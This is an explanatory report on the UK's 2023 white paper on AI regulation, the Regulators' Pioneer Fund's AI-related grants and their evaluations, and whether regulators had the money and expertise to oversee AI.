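# The Regulators' Pioneer Fund and the UK's 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation

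## How the 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators

On 29 March 2023 the UK government proposed to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) without creating an AI regulator and, at first, without passing an AI law. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the plan to Parliament as a white paper, a document that sets out government policy proposals. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, which are public bodies with legal powers to supervise particular fields. For instance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms. Each regulator would deal with AI within its remit, meaning the activities and firms for which it is legally responsible.

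This approach depends on the regulators having staff who understand AI, money to pay them and legal powers that reach the firms in question. In the white paper, the department (DSIT) conceded that many regulators had gaps in their expertise. One existing source of money was the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, a government competition that had given regulators time-limited grants since 2018 for projects that help businesses innovate. Some of those grants paid for work on AI.

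In July 2022 the government published a policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, with non-binding principles similar to those in the white paper and only a small layer of coordination above the regulators. More than 130 organisations and individuals responded during the ten-week response period. DSIT reported strong support for leaving AI to existing bodies, but respondents also described expensive confusion when no regulator was clearly responsible for an issue, and some doubted that anyone could enforce principles that had no legal force. Ministers responded to the first complaint by giving central government a larger role. In response to the second, they said only that they might later introduce a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles.

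### How the model was meant to work

DSIT described AI by two traits, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than giving it a legal definition. Adaptive systems learn patterns from data and draw inferences their programmers did not foresee, which makes the results hard to explain. AI systems are also autonomous, in that some can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. Regulators could develop narrower definitions for their own fields.

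The government then issues five principles for the responsible use of AI, which build on principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
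- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee their systems effectively, with clear lines of responsibility.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision or outcome that harms them.

Next, each regulator works out what the principles mean in its own field and publishes guidance, including what compliance looks like. It may decide that a principle requires no action in its sector, and it must choose between principles when they conflict. DSIT's example of a conflict is a fairness check that an auditor can hardly carry out without access to sensitive personal data. DSIT expected regulators to write joint guidance for products that fall under more than one remit.

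The framework's legal force comes from existing statutes. The Equality Act 2010 covers discriminatory outcomes, data protection law covers the personal data that goes into a system, and product safety and consumer law cover some goods and services that contain AI. Ignoring one of the white paper's principles does not by itself break the law, so a regulator can act against a company only if its conduct also breaches a requirement the regulator already enforces. The white paper acknowledges that the initial approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress".

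The white paper lists seven "central functions", the tasks that government kept for itself. Officials would monitor and evaluate the whole framework, help regulators apply the principles consistently, and assess risks that cut across sectors. They would also watch for new developments, support innovators through regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), educate businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with other countries' rules.

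The first three matter most to the design because they are meant to catch problems that separate regulators would miss. If two regulators interpret "fairness" in conflicting ways, officials should notice and help to reconcile them. If a risk falls outside every regulator's remit, the central risk team should propose a remedy, such as changing a regulator's remit. The government would keep a register of AI risks across the economy for regulators to use. These functions give the centre no power to direct regulators, and DSIT said they would not undermine regulators' independence.

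### The recruitment company

DSIT applied the model to a fictional business, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose services include software that automatically shortlists candidates from their application forms. Such software may discriminate against groups that employers have historically not selected for certain jobs.

Three regulators have to cooperate on AI in recruitment. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) deals with discrimination, the ICO with candidates' personal data, and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate with the conduct of recruitment agencies. Government would support and encourage them to issue joint guidance with other organisations in the employment sector on three of the five principles: fairness, transparency and explainability, and contestability and redress. DSIT suggested that the guidance could specify what information a business should provide when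 it introduces an AI system and how it should check its suppliers, such as through due diligence or an impact assessment. The guidance could also propose proportionate ways to detect, reduce and monitor bias, and ways for candidates to contest a result. The regulators could also direct the company to existing technical standards on transparency and reducing bias.

DSIT did not divide this work among the three bodies, but their remits suggest what each would do. The EHRC would have to explain when a skewed shortlist amounts to unlawful discrimination. The ICO would need to tell the company what fair processing requires and which safeguards apply when software alone makes the decision. The Inspectorate would fit both answers to the rules that agencies already follow.

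This is a sensible picture of what good regulation might look like, but it describes only what the regulators "could" do. The model does not require any of them to act, put one of them in charge, or set a date. If the Inspectorate has nobody free who understands automated shortlisting, the guidance comes out late or without its contribution. A rejected candidate has the same legal claims as before, though the guidance may better explain how to bring them.

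DSIT's next steps partly support this. In February 2024 it asked thirteen regulators and the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department, to publish their strategic approaches to AI by 30 April. The request went to the EHRC and the ICO but not to the Inspectorate. In the same document, DSIT promised its own updated guidance on AI in recruitment for that spring.

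### Why regulate uses, and why no new regulator

The government argued for regulating uses of AI because the same technology can be trivial in one setting and dangerous in another. DSIT gave the example of critical infrastructure, where some AI systems only spot superficial scratches on machinery. It also argued that a chatbot sorting customer requests for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. Rules for particular technologies would also need rigid definitions, which quickly become outdated. Regulators told the department that a risk assessment should include the harm of not using AI, for instance in healthcare, a harm that only someone who knows the setting can judge.

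Labour kept this reasoning after winning the general election of July 2024. On 20 May 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the House of Commons that ministers were ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", as Westminster Brief records. The argument is weakest for foundation models, which are trained on very broad data and adapted to many tasks rather than defined by a single use.

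DSIT also argued that existing regulators are best placed to analyse risks and enforce rules in their own areas, and that a new cross-sector AI regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with their work. The argument has some merit, since an AI regulator would have to learn medicine, finance and aviation or defer to the bodies that know them, and every case would start with the question of who was in charge. But having many regulators also causes confusion. Another of DSIT's fictional companies, an insurer that wants to set premiums with AI, must comply with data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law, and delays its product because it cannot work out how. DSIT offered the insurer new or joint guidance, template risk assessments and technical standards, supported by central coordination and a sandbox in which several regulators would advise companies.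 These might help the insurer understand the regulators' requirements, but it would still have to satisfy each regulator.

In 2022 some respondents proposed a "Centre for AI Governance" to map risks and look for gaps, and others wanted one existing regulator to take the lead. The 2023 consultation drew 409 written responses, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also spoke with 364 people in meetings and workshops. According to the department's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to that consultation, some respondents asked for AI legislation, a new AI regulator and strict rules for certain uses. Most respondents thought that people harmed by AI lacked adequate ways to seek redress, and some wanted a single AI ombudsman to take complaints from any sector.

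Nearly all respondents to the consultation agreed that regulators were best placed to apply the principles, but said government would have to improve regulators' capability for this to work. Half thought DSIT had the balance between innovation and risk about right, and some of the others thought it had put growth ahead of safety.

The European Union instead adopted a statute, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act bans a few practices, lists high-risk uses and places legal obligations directly on the companies that build or use high-risk systems, with large fines for breaches. Software that filters job applications is on the high-risk list. Under the Act as adopted, the builder of Good AI Recruitment's shortlisting tool would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data and document how it works, and the company using it would have to have a competent person oversee it. Under the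 UK model, the company has only the duties that equality, data protection and employment agency law already imposed.

Two features of the EU's AI Act make its contrast with the UK approach less sharp. Its list of high-risk uses is narrower than the UK's talk of blanket rules might suggest. For critical infrastructure, the list covers AI that serves as a safety component, so a scratch detector would normally fall outside it. The Act also leaves much of its enforcement to national authorities, some of which are existing sector regulators. A country could therefore have a general AI law without a single AI regulator. In 2023 the UK chose neither and emphasised central coordination.

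### What became of the central functions

Under the white paper's timetable, DSIT would have six months to respond to the consultation, issue the principles to regulators with initial guidance, and publish a roadmap for the central functions. Within a year it would publish proposals for monitoring and evaluation. A draft risk register for consultation and a first evaluation report would follow, and the report would cover whether the framework needed legislation.

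The response came out on 6 February 2024, more than four months late, along with the guidance for regulators and a roadmap for 2024. Labour, then in opposition, complained to PoliticsHome that the UK was lagging while the EU finalised its law. DSIT announced that it had recruited a team to monitor risks across sectors, with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law. It promised a steering committee of government representatives and key regulators by spring 2024, and consultations that year on the risk register and the plan for evaluating the framework.

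The risk team is the clearest example of the government doing what it had planned. Feryal Clark, a minister in the new Labour government, told Parliament in September 2024 that DSIT had set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 and introduced the register the same year. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions, includes her answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Saqib Bhatti, answering for the previous government that February, had said that the team assesses risks, monitors those on the register and identifies who in government is responsible for each, according to Parallel Parliament. The register was still in use in February 2026, when the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that it covered risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, including scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, according to Parallel Parliament's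 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

When an MP asked in 2024 how many risks the register held, DSIT replied that publishing it "will commence from Spring 2024", according to Parallel Parliament. That December, the site also records, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government intended to introduce the register at all, which suggests it had still not been published. Lord Vallance replied as minister. In 2023, ministers had cited his review of digital regulation as a reason not to legislate early. Neither Clark nor Jarvis pointed to a published version. A private register can still help civil servants, and some entries on national security would probably have to stay secret. But in 2024 DSIT had described the register as a "single source of truth" for outside groups as well as regulators and departments, and outside groups can use only the parts that are published.

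It is harder to tell whether the steering committee and the evaluation plan went ahead. DSIT set a date of spring 2024 for both, but that does not show whether the committee met or the consultation took place. The evaluation plan is the more important of the two because ministers had said they would legislate for the duty on regulators only if monitoring showed a need for it. Under the plan, the department would assess its own policy, and the white paper left open whether an independent body should eventually take over.

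In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology preferred a sandbox in which experts from several regulators would give companies tailored advice. Its *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from October 2025, proposed a more ambitious sandbox for the whole economy, which would modify particular regulations, under safeguards, for AI products that current rules hold back. Two and a half years after the white paper, the government was still collecting views on how such a scheme should work.

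On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would break up DSIT and divide its functions among other departments. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, moved to the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The announcement did not specify who would take over the Central AI Risk Function or the work of coordinating regulators. The policy those functions were meant to keep coherent remained in place. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that at the start of December 2026 ministers still had no dedicated AI law to propose and planned to seek international agreement on safeguards first, through the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

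## What the Regulators' Pioneer Fund paid for

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy launched the Regulators' Pioneer Fund more than four years before the white paper. It had business innovation in mind, according to Kantar Public's *Evaluation of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (round 1)* (2021), which the department commissioned. DSIT took the competition over in 2023 and later ran it through its Regulatory Innovation Office, a unit that tries to remove regulatory obstacles to new technology. The fund was not set up to prepare regulators to supervise AI, which was one of many subjects that qualified, alongside drones, hydrogen aircraft and food allergy labels.

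### How a grant works

Under the rules in DSIT's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 4* (2025), any body with a regulatory function, as defined in the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, can apply for a grant, including local authorities. The applicant may bring in businesses, universities, charities or other regulators as partners, but it remains responsible for the whole project.

Assessors mark a set of answers of up to 300 words each. They give up to 20 marks each for evidence of a problem for business, fit with official priorities, the team and its resources, and the plan for managing the project, and up to 10 for the value that public money would add. Round 3 had the same word limit. Some applicants working on machine learning told the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) that 300 words were too few to explain their projects to a non-specialist, according to its final evaluation,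 *Evaluation of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Round 3)* (Kotecha, Link and Stevens, 2025).

DSIT does not use the Fund for projects that improve a regulator's own performance without significant benefits to businesses or innovators, or for projects that would need continuing government money to deliver their economic benefits. Past winners have to explore a new area in any new bid, so they cannot get more money to fully test or put into use what they developed the first time. The Fund therefore pays for a first trial, and the regulator has to find the money for routine use elsewhere.

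A winner then has a fixed period for its project and must spend each year's allocation within that financial year. In round 3, regulators spent their own money first and claimed it back from the government each month. According to NatCen's interim evaluation, *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3* (2025), teams had to forecast the monthly costs of experimental work and worried about losing unspent money at the end of March. Officials often let them revise their forecasts. At the end of a project, the regulator reports on what it learned and gives the evaluators its data.

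The government has run four rounds, with up to £31.2 million available in all.

| Round | Opened | Money available | Awards | Length of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2018 | Up to £10m | 15 projects won funding and 14 went ahead | 6 to 18 months |
| 2 | May 2021 | Up to £3.7m | 21 projects from 41 applications, at most £200,000 each | At least 6 months, ending by March 2022 |
| 3 | July 2022 | Up to £12m | 24 projects from 44 applications, at most £1m each | 8 months, or 12 to 18 months |
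| 4 | May 2025 | Up to £5.5m | Grants of £50,000 to £1m each | 6 to 12 months, ending by September 2026 |

Official counts of first-round projects differ because one dropped out. Kantar Public counted 15 winners, one of which decided early on not to continue, and described the other 14. DSIT's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3*, a page that introduces the final evaluation, gives 14. DSIT announced the round 4 winners on 22 October 2025.

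### The AI projects

In round 1, the Intellectual Property Office used its grant to develop AI tools that would speed up applications for trade marks and other rights. That project applied AI to a regulator's own work, whereas the white paper depended on regulators overseeing other people's AI. Three projects in round 3 addressed that task directly. All three were due to start in January 2023, almost three months before the white paper came out, so ministers could cite them as examples but had not commissioned them to support the new framework.

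The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) received £170,950 to try out a regulatory sandbox with the Environment Agency. According to the government's list of winners, *Projects selected for the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (2022)*, it was to be the first sandbox run by UK nuclear regulators. The ONR planned to take two possible uses of AI in the nuclear industry and work out with developers how each could be deployed. These discussions would stay separate from the ONR's formal decisions, so developers could get early advice without it counting as approval. The grant mainly paid for a procedure, which the ONR has continued to use. In 2025 the ONR won a further £261,028 from the Regulatory Innovation Office's AI Capability Fund for sandboxing on computer vision and data classification, according to its *ONR awarded quarter of a million pounds to develop AI capability* (2025).

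The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) received £167,863 to work on AI that helps doctors make clinical decisions. Its application distinguished explainability from interpretability, which people often confuse. An algorithm is explainable if someone can find out which factors it considered and how much weight it gave them, and interpretable if a doctor can see what the result means for their patient. The agency wanted a workable way to handle both transparent models and "black box" models, whose reasoning users cannot inspect directly. NatCen describes the intended result as principles for the safe use of AI in clinical pathways. This is close to what the government later asked of every regulator under the white paper's transparency principle. The agency also hoped that doctors who understood the technology would be more willing to use it.

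The ICO received £199,391 to pilot a joint advice service for firms whose products fall under several regulators. DSIT cited this project in a case study in the white paper, which is the clearest link between the Fund and the AI framework.

The three grants totalled £538,204, less than 5% of the roughly £11.4 million in awards the government listed for round 3. The MHRA alone received more, £750,387, for a project on synthetic (computer-generated) patient data. The project studied whether artificial patients could enlarge small clinical trials or replace a control group, the patients who do not get the new treatment. When ministers launched round 4, they presented this project as AI that speeds up clinical trials. In the same announcement, *New funding for regulators to cut red tape*, Puja Myles of the MHRA described a more modest result, that the agency better understood when synthetic data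 could boost a trial's sample size.

### From advice pilot to AI and Digital Hub

The ICO ran its pilot for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which it works with the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. A firm with a new digital product may need answers from all four. The project team was to study what such firms wanted, try out a service with them, and report by August 2023 on whether and how the DRCF should introduce it.

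The government backed the idea the following month with about £2 million for a one-year trial, roughly ten times the original grant. The DRCF opened the service, the AI and Digital Hub, in April 2024. If a firm's questions about an AI or digital product concerned at least two of the four regulators, the firm could submit them and receive a joint informal answer. The answers did not bind the regulators or suspend any rule. The DRCF also published anonymised case studies for other firms with similar questions.

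This is the Fund's best example of a small grant leading to something larger, but it also shows how long it can take to turn a trial into a permanent service. After the trial year, the government's next award funded a different kind of help. In September 2025 the forum received £800,000 from the AI Capability Fund to develop a prototype digital library, a "one-stop-shop" of regulatory information for innovators (DRCF, 2025). A library costs less per user than tailored advice and can reach far more firms. It is less useful to a firm whose product raises a question that nobody has answered yet, which is the kind of firm the ICO designed its pilot for.

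The hub was also the closest the government came to the multi-regulator sandbox promised in the white paper. Experts from several regulators jointly advised a firm, but firms did not test products under supervision. The idea of a shared sandbox dates back to at least 2018, when one of the Fund's first grants paid the Financial Conduct Authority to study whether a cross-sector sandbox was feasible. DSIT proposed the more ambitious AI Growth Lab in October 2025.

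Good AI Recruitment, the white paper's fictional company, would have got only part of the help it needed from the hub. The ICO belongs to the DRCF, so the company could have asked about candidates' personal data. But its main concern, whether a skewed shortlist amounts to unlawful discrimination, is a matter for a regulator outside the forum. Neither the Equality and Human Rights Commission nor the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate is a member.

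### What the evaluators found

NatCen evaluated round 3 using contribution analysis, a method for deciding whether a programme helped to cause a change when there is no control group. It first set out, step by step, how the Fund was supposed to work. For example, a grant lets a team test a new approach, senior managers see it working, and the regulator becomes more willing to adopt it. NatCen then collected evidence on each step and considered what else might explain the result.

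The interim evaluation, published in May 2025, covered the nine eight-month projects. NatCen based it on 47 "data collection encounters", though the methods chapter gives 38. Thirty were interviews, 18 of them with the leaders of the nine projects, and most of the rest were reports by the project teams. Project leaders said their teams now saw helping innovators as part of their job and worked more closely with other regulators and with firms. Some doubted that the change had spread beyond their own team. NatCen found little evidence of new products, but pointed out that the projects had only just finished.

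The final evaluation, which DSIT published in May 2026, covered all 24 projects and drew on 99 encounters. Kotecha and colleagues rated the evidence for six claims about the Fund on a scale from very weak to very strong. They found strong evidence that the grants had made regulators more willing to support innovation, more able to do so, and readier to cooperate with each other. They found moderate evidence of better engagement with industry, and weak evidence that funded projects had influenced other regulators and that the Fund had improved the regulatory environment as a whole. They said the evidence for the last two claims was missing rather than unfavourable.

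Projects may need more than time to produce new products. Kantar Public found that in round 1, 15 products, processes or services entered trials within 18 months and none reached the market. When NatCen returned to five of those projects about five years later, it still found limited evidence of new products and services. One project had led to a competition that helped two charities develop prototypes.

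Interviews with grant holders are good evidence of how a scheme runs. Grant holders know where the process got stuck, and they have little reason to invent complaints about a funder they may need again. Their praise deserves more caution, because they were judging their own work and many hoped for further funding. They also cannot observe what their regulator would have done without the grant. For the claim about culture, the evaluators did not hear from the senior managers whose attitudes were supposed to have changed. They interviewed some businesses that took part in projects but none that did not. NatCen chose the five round 1 projects in the interim evaluation partly on officials' guesses about which had produced lasting results, so they were not a random sample.

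The government was less careful with this evidence than the evaluators. *New funding for regulators to cut red tape* says the interim evaluation found that round 3 helped to trial approaches "that would not have happened otherwise". The project leaders believed this, and they may well be right, but NatCen had no comparison that could establish it.

Unsuccessful applicants offer the closest thing to a comparison. Some dropped their projects for lack of money, while others planned to continue more slowly or wait for another round. This supports the project leaders' view, but the evidence comes from only a handful of interviews. Spending decisions are stronger evidence, because a regulator short of money has to give up something else to keep a project going. Kotecha and colleagues report that about half of the round 3 projects had secured a way to continue. Six regulators or local authorities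 would pay for the work themselves, five had found other funders (mostly government departments), and one planned to charge users.

### What short grants can build

Winners of the eight-month grants had four to five weeks, over Christmas, between hearing the result and starting work. First-time applicants found this too short to recruit staff and form partnerships, while experienced applicants had lined up contractors and colleagues before hearing the result. DSIT records that the nine projects ended in November 2023, about three months later than planned.

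This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because few regulators have spare AI specialists to move onto a project. A team that cannot hire in five weeks borrows colleagues or brings in contractors. Some contractors did good work, but NatCen heard of one that completely failed to deliver the innovation it was hired to develop and test. Even when a contractor succeeds, much of the expertise can leave with it. Kotecha and colleagues list the expiry of short-term staff contracts among the factors that determine whether a regulator can continue the work after the grant ends.

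Project leaders, however, insisted that without the money the work would not have happened at all, or would have happened piecemeal two to ten years later. Describing the team's other work, one told NatCen, "We generally have no time whatsoever, we really struggle." Both accounts are believable. A grant can free existing staff from daily duties for eight months, which is enough to test a procedure, write guidance or get to know the right people at another regulator, but it is a poor way to build a permanent AI team. The round 1 projects suggest how much can last. One regulator credited its grant with much of the growth of its innovation and technology team, from two people to about four.

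The competition also tends to favour regulators that already have some capacity. Kotecha and colleagues report that some bodies did not apply because they had no time to write a bid or plan a project, but warn that they spoke to few such bodies. If this is common, the Fund misses the regulators that the white paper's model most needed to strengthen.

Most of the Fund's AI work helps firms reach the market, through early advice, clearer guidance or a sandbox. Once a product is in use, regulators have to supervise it by inspecting systems, investigating complaints and penalising firms that break the law. Some of the new skills are useful for both. An ONR inspector who has worked through an AI proposal in a sandbox should be better at judging the same technology in a nuclear plant. The Fund has also paid for some enforcement work. In round 3, Powys County Council received £818,798 to help housing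 authorities share intelligence and target the worst landlords, with the argument that honest businesses would face fewer visits.

But the overlap depends on the project team passing on what it learns to the people who carry out checks, and some businesses told the evaluators that new approaches had not reached their compliance staff. The Fund's rules do little to help. The ICO could win a grant to advise Good AI Recruitment before it launches its shortlisting software. To win one for more investigators to examine such software after candidates complained, the ICO would have to show a significant benefit to business, finish within a year and manage without further government money, so in practice it would have to pay for them from its ordinary budget.

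## Whether regulators had the skills and money for the task

DSIT knew in March 2023 that many regulators were short of people who understood AI. Its white paper listed gaps in AI expertise, including knowledge of the technology, of how businesses used it, and of how AI products fell under several regulators' remits. It also listed gaps in organisational capacity, meaning regulators' ability to adapt as new uses appeared, share what they learned among their staff and work with other regulators. DSIT suggested a common pool of experts or more support for joint bodies such as the DRCF, but attached no dedicated money to either.

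Mhairi Aitken and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had reached a similar view in *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022). They interviewed staff at a range of regulators, found that many had the same needs, and proposed a shared hub. The main argument for sharing is that a small regulator may need expert answers to hard technical questions about AI only a few times a year, which is too seldom to justify a specialist's salary.

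### The case for spending as much as on nuclear or rail safety

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies how data and AI affect society, argued for far more money for regulators in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). The report draws on desk research, two expert roundtables, legal analysis by the law firm AWO and a nationally representative survey of attitudes to 17 AI technologies. In the survey, 62% of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Asked who should make sure that AI is used safely, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer.

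The institute judged the government's plan by three tests:

- Coverage: whether protections reach every part of the economy in which organisations use AI. The institute found significant legal gaps.
- Capability: whether regulators, and others who hold AI users to account, have the powers, skills and money they need.
- Urgency: whether the government would act before foundation models made existing harms more widespread.

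Under the second test, the institute based its case for funding on a comparison between AI and other regulated fields. AI is a general-purpose technology that affects people's safety and will increasingly form part of the country's digital infrastructure. Civil nuclear power, civil aviation, medicines, road and rail also combine safety risks with national importance, and regulation in those fields costs "tens of millions of pounds, if not higher" each year. The institute expected governing AI to be a task on a similar scale, whether the work fell to one regulator or many. It wanted new money for monitoring and enforcement at regulators whose remits span the economy, such as the ICO and the EHRC, and more for policy staff in central government. It welcomed the idea of pooling expertise but doubted that this would be enough without significant new resources for the regulators themselves.

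The comparison with nuclear regulation gives only an order of magnitude. The institute did not estimate how many cases regulators would handle or how many people they would need, and a survey and two roundtables could hardly have produced those figures. Nuclear regulation is expensive partly because an operator has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its installation is safe, and inspectors have to examine it before they permit the activity. The comparison leaves this out, and the white paper required nothing like it for AI. The institute did want regulators to have powers over developers before a product reaches the market, which would bring the cost of regulating AI closer to that of nuclear regulation.

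There is also some double counting, because the budgets for nuclear, aviation, medicines, road and rail regulation already pay for some oversight of AI in those fields. The argument is much stronger for the ICO and the EHRC. Complaints about Good AI Recruitment's shortlisting software would go to one or both of them, as would many complaints about AI in lending, housing and insurance. Neither can leave these complaints to a better-funded specialist, and the institute thought it unrealistic to expect them to act as a backstop for every sector with their existing resources.

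To build capability beyond the regulators, the institute asked for funding for trade unions, consumer groups and charities, which are often in close contact with the people AI affects and can help them seek redress. It also supported the growth of AI assurance, in which outside specialists check whether a system is trustworthy, but warned that the market was young and that policymakers might rely on it too much.

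### Ten million pounds and no shared team

When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on the white paper, most respondents favoured a pooled team of AI experts. In its February 2024 response, DSIT dropped the idea and announced £10 million to "jumpstart" regulators' AI capabilities. It said the money would help regulators develop research and practical tools, laying the foundations for their own expertise and everyday ability to deal with AI risks in their fields. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, also undertook to use future investments in AI research to support regulators' skills.

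Building expertise inside each regulator has advantages. A data scientist who works among nuclear inspectors learns how a nuclear site runs and can't be reassigned to another regulator's emergency. But this works best for regulators that can already recruit and manage such people. The Ada Lovelace Institute had pointed out that regulators with little digital experience have small AI teams or none, and would gain more from central support unless they received extra money reserved for AI. Without a central pool of experts, these regulators depended heavily on how the £10 million was divided.

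The sum was also a small part of the package of over £100 million for AI that DSIT announced that day. Nine research hubs received £80 million of it, and a partnership with the United States received £9 million.

Money was slow to reach regulators. Later in 2024, when an MP asked how much of the £10 million the government had allocated, ministers replied that they were still working out how to allocate it. They expected to launch a fund that summer and spend the money in that financial year and the next, Parallel Parliament records. The government changed after the July election. In January 2025 the new government's AI Opportunities Action Plan included a commitment to fund regulators to expand their AI capabilities, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Government commits to fund regulators to enable AI growth*.

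That April, a member of the House of Lords reminded ministers that the government had admitted regulators' capabilities needed much improvement, and asked for reassurance. Lord Vallance replied by citing the Regulatory Innovation Office and the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). The Pioneer Fund was a weak answer because its rules exclude projects that only improve a regulator's own performance.

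By October 2025 the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) had awarded £3.6 million that year through what it called its new AI Capability Fund. This may be part of the £10 million promised in February 2024, under another name. The purpose is similar, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's project was due to finish in March 2026, when ministers had planned to finish spending the money. But neither that office nor the DRCF mentioned the earlier promise when announcing its award. If it is the same money, the other £6.4 million either reached regulators by another route or had not been awarded some twenty months after ministers announced it.

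### What the comparison with Microsoft shows

*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published in May by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, concludes that the AI challenge for regulators "can be summed up in a single word: capacity". The committee had taken evidence from 33 witnesses and received more than 100 written submissions. It called the £10 million "clearly insufficient" and calculated that an equal share for each of the 14 bodies asked for AI plans that spring would be about £714,000, or 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in the UK.

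The committee's arithmetic is right, but its percentage makes the sum look smaller than it is because it compares one-fourteenth of the regulators' £10 million with all of Microsoft's turnover, about £8.4 billion. The full £10 million is about 0.12% of that turnover. Much of what Microsoft sells in the UK is also not AI, and a company's sales do not determine the cost of supervising it. A regulator can oversee a very large firm cheaply if the firm's products are simple and its records are good.

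Staff costs are a better guide. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year, including pension and equipment, £714,000 would pay for three or four specialists for two years. That would be a real improvement for a regulator with no AI staff, but it would make little difference to the ICO, which has to oversee personal data in every industry. In either case, the specialists would have to leave or be paid from another budget when the money ran out.

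According to the committee's report, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools for departments, needed an estimated £101 million over five years, or about £20 million a year. The £10 million for regulators was spread over two years, which gave the fourteen bodies £5 million a year between them. The committee did not compare the two figures, but the government was planning to spend about four times as much a year on the incubator as it had added for regulators to oversee the use of AI.

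Microsoft's turnover is more relevant to who should pay. The committee suggested that the next government consider a one-off or annual levy on industry to supplement or replace public money for regulators' AI work. The Financial Conduct Authority already gets all its money from the firms it regulates, and the ICO combines fees with a government grant. A levy could cover AI developers that no sector regulator charges, and judging by the committee's figures, large ones could easily afford it.

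However, a levy alone would not be enough for every regulator. Ofcom charges fees to broadcasters, telecoms providers and postal firms, but the Treasury caps its total spending. Its chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told the committee that the cap had stayed flat in cash terms for many years, so inflation had reduced what Ofcom could buy. Ofcom could not spend money from a levy unless the Treasury also raised the cap.

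The government replied in January 2025. It said it was committed to ensuring that regulators had "the right expertise and resources" and would provide funding to boost their AI capabilities, according to a summary by the lawyer Tom Whittaker in *Governance of AI*. Whittaker mentions no decision on a levy and no new funding amount.

### What regulators said about their own capacity

Ministers had asked each regulator for a plan by 30 April 2024 covering its current expertise and the AI risks in its field, according to the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. How regulators described themselves depended partly on their size and partly on what they were asked to do.

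All four members of the DRCF assured the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that they could cope with the spread of AI among the firms they regulate. The claim is plausible because these are large regulators that deal with digital firms every day, but they also had an obvious reason to sound competent in front of MPs. Dawes said Ofcom had become good at finding efficiencies but would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI. Ofcom was also taking on extensive new powers under the Online Safety Act 2023, so the same budget had to cover growing work in both areas.

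Other regulators were less confident. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethical standards, reported in March 2024 that many regulators had made AI a strategic priority, but some told it that tight budgets limited how quickly and widely they could act. A House of Lords committee had expressed concern in February that some regulators lacked the resources even for their existing work.

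A specialist regulator can be short of AI skills even when it has experience with the technology, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) shows. The ONR published research on AI in 2021, ran the sandbox that the Pioneer Fund paid for, and wrote shared principles with its American and Canadian counterparts. Yet its bid to the AI Capability Fund, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), includes a contract for outside AI expertise. The ONR would supply the project lead and specialists in two or three technical disciplines. The contractor would run a workshop on how to check that an AI system is safe, support detailed sessions on two test cases, and help write the report.

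The test cases were AI that interprets X-ray images of welds and AI that sorts nuclear waste by how radioactive it is. For each, the ONR and the Environment Agency planned to outline a mock safety case with industry. The participants could then argue about a concrete claim, such as whether a human check would catch the software's mistakes. This is a good way for inspectors to learn, and the ONR promised to share the lessons with its wider body of inspectors. The ONR also hired a contractor, who had to have experience of building regulators' AI capability and training their staff. A team shared between regulators might have supplied this help, and the ONR might then not have needed to find a contractor within a few months.

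The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, a review of ten regulators including the ICO, the medicines regulator and the EHRC, found that some had since been slower than others to take account of developments in AI. Possible reasons include a lack of money, AI mattering less in some fields, and managers having different priorities.

### Regulating AI and regulating with AI

Money for "AI capability" can help a regulator oversee the AI that firms use, as the white paper's model required, or it can buy AI tools for the regulator's own work. The objectives of the 2025 funding, as quoted in the ONR's bid, included both. One was to develop the regulation of AI in the UK, and another was to explore new approaches to regulation by using AI to improve outcomes such as public safety and economic growth.

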